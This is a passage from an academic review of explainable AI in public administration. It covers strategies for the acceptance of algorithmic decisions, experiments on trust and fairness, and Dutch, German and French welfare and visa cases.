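In the sixth strategy, designers decide which values to protect and build the algorithm to protect them. De Bruijn and colleagues suggest making the algorithm ignore data that might lead to discrimination, such as age, gender and race, then checking whether those characteristics still affect its proposed decisions. They expect this to make the parties state openly which values they want to protect, which could make their choices easier to debate.

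Ignoring a characteristic fails when other variables stand in for it, as de Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen argue from their American case. The verification step is therefore essential, but it needs the data that the model leaves out. An agency can't check whether its model wrongly flags more people of Moroccan descent unless someone knows, or can estimate, who they are. One solution is to give this information to auditors but not to the model.

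Leaving out a characteristic such as race or gender can also lead to worse outcomes, as Nyarko, Goel and Sommers warn in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*. Suppose a group of defendants with two earlier convictions has equal numbers of men and women, and 40 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women reoffend. A model that can't use gender gives them all a risk of 30 per cent. If judges detain everyone above 25 per cent, they will detain all the women, although the women's actual risk is below the limit. If the model used gender, the judges would release the women, but they would then treat a man and a woman with identical records differently. Designers who name "equality" as a value still have to choose between these two ideas of equal treatment.

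### Professionals who challenge the algorithm

The last strategy keeps experienced officials involved because they have tacit knowledge, which they acquired through practice and which isn't recorded in any database. In the visa example, officers and the algorithm would assess the same applications. Where their judgments differ, the agency would investigate why and use the answer to improve the algorithm or the way officers use it. This addresses the algorithm's trouble with context, but it takes time because officers assess cases that the software was meant to handle for them.

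Most experiments test a different arrangement, in which officials see the advice before they decide. Janssen led one of them with Hartog and colleagues, *Will Algorithms Blind People?* (2020), although de Bruijn and colleagues don't cite it. It gave participants 30 asylum and residence-permit cases to grant or reject. Some had no algorithm, some saw a machine-learning recommendation with a level of certainty, and others saw a recommendation with the written rules behind it. Half of the recommendations were wrong.

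| Average correct decisions out of 30 | No algorithm | Machine learning | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without experience | 21.20 | 23.13 | 24.33 |
| With experience | 25.20 | 26.17 | 27.27 |
| All participants | 23.20 | 24.65 | 25.80 |

Participants did not follow the advice blindly, since anyone who did would have scored 15. With written rules, they must have overruled at least 11 of the 15 wrong recommendations on average. Recommendations that are right half the time on a yes-or-no question are no more informative than a coin toss, so the improvement probably came from something else, such as the rules prompting people to check the facts.

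These results are weaker evidence about experienced caseworkers than they seem. Most participants were master's students, and "experienced" meant that they had applied for a Dutch permit or visa. The experiment also excluded contested cases, so that every case had a correct answer. Within those limits, it supports using readable rules for a high-impact decision, and Janssen and colleagues advise agencies that already use rules to be reluctant to replace them with machine learning. This is hard to reconcile with the later article, which recommends rule-based systems only where little is at stake.

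Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found no such benefit from explanation when they tested professionals in *‘Just like I thought’* (2023). They asked 124 Dutch police officers where they would go to intercept a fleeing suspect after a burglary, a cash-machine robbery or a stabbing. A mock AI system recommended one of two locations. Its choice sometimes matched what officers would expect, such as a spot near the motorway after a cash-machine robbery, and sometimes didn't. Half the experimental groups also received a one-sentence explanation of the recommendation.

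On a seven-point scale, officers' trust in unexplained advice averaged 5.26 when it matched their professional judgment and 4.73 when it did not. Matching advice had a statistically significant effect on trust (p = 0.003), but explanations did not (p = 0.328). Officers who trusted the advice more were more likely to follow it. The two experiments don't contradict each other, because Janssen and colleagues counted correct decisions and showed full rules, whereas Selten and colleagues measured trust and offered a single sentence of explanation. But the police study exposes a weakness in the strategy, which is that officers will tend to challenge advice that contradicts their judgment and miss the algorithm's errors when they would have made the same ones.

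Prejudice could be one such shared error. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) asked people to imagine sitting on a school board that had to dismiss one of three teachers. Each teacher had a written evaluation and a score, which came either from an algorithm or from human consultants. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe.

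In the first experiment, with 605 citizens, 11.5 per cent followed the algorithm's score and 11.9 per cent followed the consultants'. A second experiment, with 904 citizens, also found no special deference to algorithms. Participants of Dutch descent followed a low score more often when the teacher had a Moroccan surname (12.3 per cent) than when the teacher did not (8.6 per cent). The evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.083 on the usual two-sided test), and the algorithm did not increase it.

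The pattern reversed in the third experiment, which involved 1,345 civil servants. They followed the low score less often for the Moroccan-Dutch teacher (5.0 per cent) than for the Dutch one (8.3 per cent), and trusted the algorithm less than they trusted the consultants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran this experiment in February 2021, just after the childcare benefits scandal had brought down the Dutch government, and they attribute the result to greater awareness of discrimination. If they are right, officials' willingness to challenge an algorithm depends partly on recent news, so an agency can't assume that this willingness will last.

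The version de Bruijn and colleagues propose avoids some of these problems if officers record their judgment before they see the algorithm's. The agency still has to find out whether the officer or the algorithm was right. It can check whether visitors went home when their visas expired, but it will never learn what the people it refused would have done.

Van Krimpen's Delft doctoral dissertation, *Public Organizations in Transition* (2026), which de Bruijn co-supervised, continues the research on professionals and moves the focus from citizens to the staff of public organisations. One of its studies treats explainable AI as a learning process in which developers and stakeholders inside the organisation interact repeatedly. Explanations are more likely to work with staff than with the general public, since staff can ask questions and request changes.

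### Amsterdam's Smart Check

De Bruijn and colleagues suggest combining negotiation, institutional checks and challenges from professionals, but say little about which strategies to combine more generally. Amsterdam's 2023 pilot of Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation, offers some evidence on a different combination. The city consulted a council that included welfare recipients, which is a weaker form of the second strategy, and tried to remove bias, in line with the sixth. It also chose an explainable model, which is not one of the seven strategies.

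Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project and published the results in 2025. An early version of the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. The developers gave some past cases more weight in the training data and others less, which nearly closed the gap in tests. But when the city tried the model on new applications, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The model was also no better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate, and the city abandoned it.

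Consultation didn't produce consensus either. The council opposed the project, but the city went ahead with the pilot anyway, so the algorithm was never negotiated in the article's sense. The attempt to protect a chosen value had mixed results. Correcting the training data removed the bias in tests, but a new bias appeared in the pilot, which the city discovered because it kept comparing error rates between groups.

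## How the article was received and what later studies found

Nobody appears to have tested the seven strategies as a set or published a detailed critique of the article, although scattered objections may exist. The clearest case of other researchers building on it is *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (2026), by Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, which comes from the same university. They cite the article mainly for its strategies, and once for the point that explanations should take account of users' technical proficiency, which echoes the article's challenge about lack of expertise. They do not use its grid, but they endorse its call to explain processes as well as algorithms and to rely more on institutions. They describe their own study, of a welfare-fraud model in Rotterdam, as a step towards putting the strategies into practice.

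They also summarise the strategies as ways to improve acceptance of XAI methods. This is slightly inaccurate, because De Bruijn and colleagues want people to accept decisions and offer the strategies partly as a substitute for XAI.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Dutch municipalities must periodically check that people on long-term welfare still qualify. Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose whom to check. Under random selection, each recipient could have expected a check about once every six years. The model combined many small decision trees and used 315 variables, including age, missed appointments and personal relationships. In 2019 it triggered 22 per cent of the city's fraud investigations. Rotterdam stopped using it in 2021, and journalists at Lighthouse Reports later found that it had selected people from vulnerable groups more often than expected.

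Buszydlik and colleagues borrowed a method from safety engineering. They mapped who controlled each step, from the consultants who recorded information about recipients to the team that investigated those recipients. They then looked for points where someone might fail to act, act too late or do something unsafe. They identified five hazards and asked whether any XAI method could help with each, assuming it worked as well as its advocates hope.

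| Hazard | What could go wrong | Could explanation help? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data | Records are biased, or variables are unsuitable for profiling | Hardly, though it may prompt officials to reconsider the variables |
| Misread results | Staff can't see why the model chose someone, so they can't correct it | Yes, in part |
| Weak transparency | Recipients don't learn that a model selected them | No, the city has to decide to tell them |
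| Unreliable complaints | Recipients depend on the money and can't easily argue with a model | Yes, by showing them what would lower their score |
| Poor feedback | The model keeps selecting people whom investigators have already cleared | No, the city has to limit repeat investigations |

Even the two favourable answers are optimistic. When Buszydlik and colleagues tried an existing algorithm for counterfactual explanations on the Rotterdam model, some of its explanations changed up to 70 variables at once, which no welfare recipient could act on. Staff looking for bias would also struggle, because the model's 315 variables form 49,455 pairs, and some of the bias concerned groups, such as single mothers, that staff could identify only by combining about five variables.

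Even with an interpretable model, the data would still have been poor, recipients would still not have known how the city had selected them, and the city could still have investigated the same person again, so at least three of the hazards would have remained. Buszydlik and colleagues add that even a simple formula would be unreadable with 315 variables. This is a good reason to use fewer variables, and interpretable models can be much shorter, so it is a weak argument against them. A model with ten variables has only 45 pairs of variables to check, and officials could discuss each variable with outside experts before including it. A short model might therefore also reduce the problem of poor data.

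The count of two hazards out of five is a poor measure of how much harm explanation could have prevented, because one hazard may have caused most of the harm. The city's welfare department declined an interview, so the analysis relies on published documents. Buszydlik and colleagues also accept that other analysts might have chosen somewhat different hazards. Still, the city could have told people about the model and limited repeat investigations through ordinary administrative decisions. This supports the article's advice to look beyond the algorithm, but the analysis did not measure public acceptance, so it does not show that the strategies would have won it.

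Rajiv (2023) came to a similar view in the master's thesis *Elucidating a 'black-box' transcends explaining the algorithm*, after interviewing 16 managers, data scientists and domain experts in two Dutch national public bodies. Many of the AI systems there never reached regular use, and some of the obstacles were organisational problems that explaining a model would not solve.

### Do explanations raise citizens' trust?

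De Bruijn and colleagues doubt that explanations reliably raise trust. Most later experimental evidence suggests that they do, at least when people read about a decision in a survey.

Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, used two scenarios that resemble two of the article's cases. In a refused visa application the official had little discretion, and in a suspected welfare fraud the official had more. The experiment separated two parts of transparency: whether outsiders have access to the algorithm, and whether the authority explains it. Explanation had the larger effect on trust, and some of the gain extended to the human decision-maker. But the effects were not robust across the two scenarios, which fits the article's view that context matters.

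Fang and colleagues repeated the study *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* in 2025. Explanation again increased trust, so the replication does not support the doubt about explanation in *The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI*. FORRT's replication record lists the outcome as "mixed". The results differed on access to the algorithm, which affected trust in the replication but not in the original study.

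The Dutch police use software that gives recommendations to citizens. For *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues (2025) built a mock version of it and ran two representative survey experiments. In the first, with 717 people, some participants received an explanation of the procedure, some the reason for the recommendation, and some both. Any of these increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second, with 1,005 people, examined specific instructions for getting the outcome participants wanted. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may respond to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains.

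The most detailed results come from the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) surveyed 4,250 people in Germany and measured perceived fairness, which is related to trust but distinct from it. Each participant read about three cases: an Afghan asylum seeker asking to move from Cologne to Hamburg to be near his sister, a mother applying for a bilingual daycare place, and a business psychology graduate applying for a master's programme in psychology.

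Participants then read the authority's letter, which either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated. There were five versions. In the daycare case, the simplest only refused the mother a place. Another added that the authority allocates places under the "applicable regulations", without explaining them. A third gave the general criteria, such as the capacity of the centres and their distance from her home. The last two added information about her own case. One said that the centres she had chosen were full, and the other said that she might have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

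The table shows how much each version raised the fairness rating on a seven-point scale, compared with a letter that gave no reasons.

| Reasons in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reference to regulations only | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Criteria and what would have changed the outcome | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Criteria and the cause in this case | +0.82 | +1.22 |

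In Henning and Langenbach's study, people rated human decisions as fairer than algorithmic ones throughout, but the difference was only about 0.2 points when the letter gave reasons about the individual case, compared with more than 0.47 with any other letter. With individual reasons, the difference almost disappeared for university admission. This counts against the article's pessimism about individual explanations, at least for people's reactions to them. The study did not test whether a truthful explanation can be produced from a complex model, because Henning and Langenbach wrote the letters themselves.

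More information did not always help. The general criteria were much longer in the university case than in the other two cases. When a human had made the university's decision, participants rated the letter with these criteria lower than the letter with an empty reference to regulations, and not significantly higher than the letter with no reasons. Henning and Langenbach suspect that people were overloaded, though their design can't establish this. They also cite earlier work in which long or complicated explanations reduced trust, so the article is right that explanations can reduce trust.

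### Why a survey is not a dispute

De Bruijn and colleagues expect distrust to be hardest to overcome where decisions are politicized and have a high impact. Of the three German cases, the asylum seeker's is probably the most politicized, and individual reasons helped least there. Stating the cause raised fairness ratings by 0.63 points, compared with 0.96 for university admission and 1.46 for daycare. Stating what would have changed the outcome raised them by 0.80 points, compared with 0.90 for university admission and 1.06 for daycare.

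This is what the article predicts, but it is weak evidence. Henning and Langenbach did not test whether these effects differed between the cases, which also differ in many other ways. The gains in the asylum case are still substantial, so the results count against the prediction if it means that explanation achieves nothing once a topic is politicized.

On the other hand, the participants were not themselves separated from a sister or waiting for a daycare place, so they had little reason to search the letter for faults. They also read only one account of the decision. In a real dispute, a lawyer, a newspaper or an opposition politician may offer a different account within days, and the person affected may discover a month later that the authority used the wrong file.

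Average acceptance also doesn't show whether a dispute will follow, because a dispute doesn't need a majority. Suppose a city refuses 1,000 applications and a better letter cuts the number of angry applicants from 200 to 80. Average acceptance has improved, but 80 people are more than enough for a court case and a campaign. A small coalition brought the case that ended SyRI, the Dutch welfare-fraud detection system, and the success of that case did not depend on the average citizen's view.

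Henning and Langenbach acknowledge that they studied decisions with fairly clear criteria and that the effect of reasons on more contested or discretionary decisions remains an open question. Their experiments suggest that the article's doubt is exaggerated for ordinary decisions, but its claim about the most politicized ones is still largely untested. A test with real applicants would need to follow complaints, appeals and press coverage for about a year.

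### Is trust the right aim?

The German study implies that an authority that only wants to appear fair can gain a third of a point by adding a sentence with no content. Henning and Langenbach treat this as good news for agencies, which can easily add such sentences, although they also say that perceived fairness should not be the only consideration. But the person who received the letter knows no more than before and may be less inclined to object.

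A hypothetical city refuses 1,000 applications, 100 of them by mistake. If it gives no explanation, 200 people appeal, including 20 who were refused by mistake. If its letter includes a reassuring but empty sentence, only 100 people appeal, and 10 of those appeals concern mistakes. If the letter lists the recorded facts instead, 100 people also appeal, but 80 of the appeals concern mistakes, because people can see which facts are wrong. An official who only counts appeals would judge the two letters equally successful, although the second reveals 70 more mistakes. Trust and fairness ratings have the same weakness unless someone also checks whether the decisions were right.

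Pamuk, a political theorist at Oxford, objects to trust as an aim of transparency because the public may be unable to evaluate the information a government releases. In that case, the release doesn't show that the government is willing to share power, and the trust it creates may be misplaced. Pamuk therefore considers it dangerous to defend transparency as a way of building trust unless institutions exist that help people judge whether the trust is deserved. The article's proposal for regulators who audit algorithms could meet part of this objection. But an audit that finds serious faults should reduce trust, and an official whose goal is acceptance may not want to publish it.

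Ehsan and Riedl's *Explainability pitfalls* (2024) distinguishes "dark patterns", which designers create to manipulate users, from pitfalls, which do harm without any intent to manipulate.

Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, describe both. In one example, a bank tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller request. This explanation may be accurate, but it leaves out that she would also have got the loan if she had been a man. In another, a judge rejects a plea agreement because of the emphasis in the explanation on the defendant's unstable employment and criminal record, even though the model's predicted risk of reoffending was low.

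Martens and colleagues list acceptance as only one of five purposes of explanation. The others are to justify individual decisions, reveal errors, improve the model, and help people learn. An explanation can serve one purpose and damage another, so an agency has to know which purposes matter to it before it can judge whether an explanation is good. Like de Bruijn and colleagues, who expect little demand for explanations where stakes and conflict are low, Martens and colleagues think some explanations are a waste of money. But their examples are hypothetical, and they leave the question of how often each kind of harm occurs to future research.

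### What else explanations could be for

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, is more pessimistic than the article. The argument starts from whether anyone can independently check a model's output. If a model classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor can take a biopsy, so there is no ethical need to know the reasons for the classification. Nobody can check in the same way whether someone was the best candidate for a job, so people need to judge the considerations behind the choice.

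Robbins argues that post-hoc explanations can't reliably supply these considerations, because the model's patterns may have no equivalent in human language and nobody can tell whether a translation is right. Relying on such explanations is like asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without speaking to its members. Robbins concludes that they may suggest ideas to researchers but have no ethical value, and that agencies should avoid black-box models wherever they need interpretability.

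The conclusion is too sweeping, because some post-hoc explanations are easy to check. If a municipality says an applicant would have received an allowance with €9,400 in savings, an auditor can enter that figure and rerun the model. This shows whether the explanation is true, though it doesn't reveal every factor the model used. The distinction between checkable and uncheckable outputs also works badly for welfare fraud. An investigation can often establish whether a suspicion was right, but the investigation itself harms an innocent person, so she has good reason to ask why the city chose her.

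In *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues focused on how explanations can help people object to decisions. They interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation, some of whom had helped to prepare the EU's AI rules. The experts often saw explanation as a precondition for challenging a decision, and one said that people don't want explainability for its own sake. They distinguished explaining how a system works from explaining the norms and reasons behind its use. They also distinguished individual appeals from collective action against a pattern of decisions, and some thought collective action was more likely to change a system.

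The interviews included the real example of the French family benefits agency, which uses a model to predict welfare fraud among 13 million households and selects about 100,000 a year for detailed investigation. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted variables and is among the easier kinds to explain. Civil-society organisations still accused the agency of discrimination in October 2024, so, as with SyRI, the model's relative simplicity did not prevent a political dispute.

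One expert said that a person flagged by this system "doesn't stand a chance", because the selection of indicators was biased against such people. Several experts thought that individual explanations and appeals would be ineffective until someone dealt with the policy itself. This is close to the article's point about wicked problems, although the experts, like Busuioc, want to help people challenge decisions rather than accept them. The opinions of fourteen experts are not enough to establish whether explanations lead people to object. Schmude and colleagues cite one study in which explanations alone did not make participants question the decision process, and another in which counterfactual explanations did.

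Pamuk sees a danger in counterfactual explanations even when they are correct. Parents who learn from a child-protection algorithm what to change to keep their child have little choice but to obey, whether or not the advice makes sense to them. This is a serious objection to the remedy Buszydlik and colleagues consider for complaints in Rotterdam. A welfare recipient who learns how to lower her fraud score gains some control over it, but the city also gains control over how she lives. Advice about whom she lives with would be harmful, though advice to attend appointments may not be, since she probably had to attend them anyway.

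Pamuk proposes instead that officials justify the whole system in public, explaining the goal they set for the algorithm, how well it meets that goal, and who gains and loses from its use. This resembles the article's strategy of explaining the design process, but the measure of success is different. In the British school-grades case, officials explained how the wish to limit grade inflation had shaped the algorithm. According to Pamuk, this helped the public trace the unfair results to particular choices, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant both lost their posts. Pamuk counts this as successful accountability, whereas an official following the article's advice would count it as a failure to win acceptance. It is hard to know how much the justification contributed, though, because students could see without it that their grades were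 too low.

Pamuk's example of openness without justification is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses to score the risk to children reported to it. The county published much of its data and method and paid for outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool is racially biased, and Pamuk argues that officials never publicly defended their trade-offs to the families most affected. Pamuk accepts that such a defence only helps if critics are paying attention and have some way to sanction officials. Welfare recipients who are afraid to complain would probably need a charity, a client council or a court to hold officials to account on their behalf.
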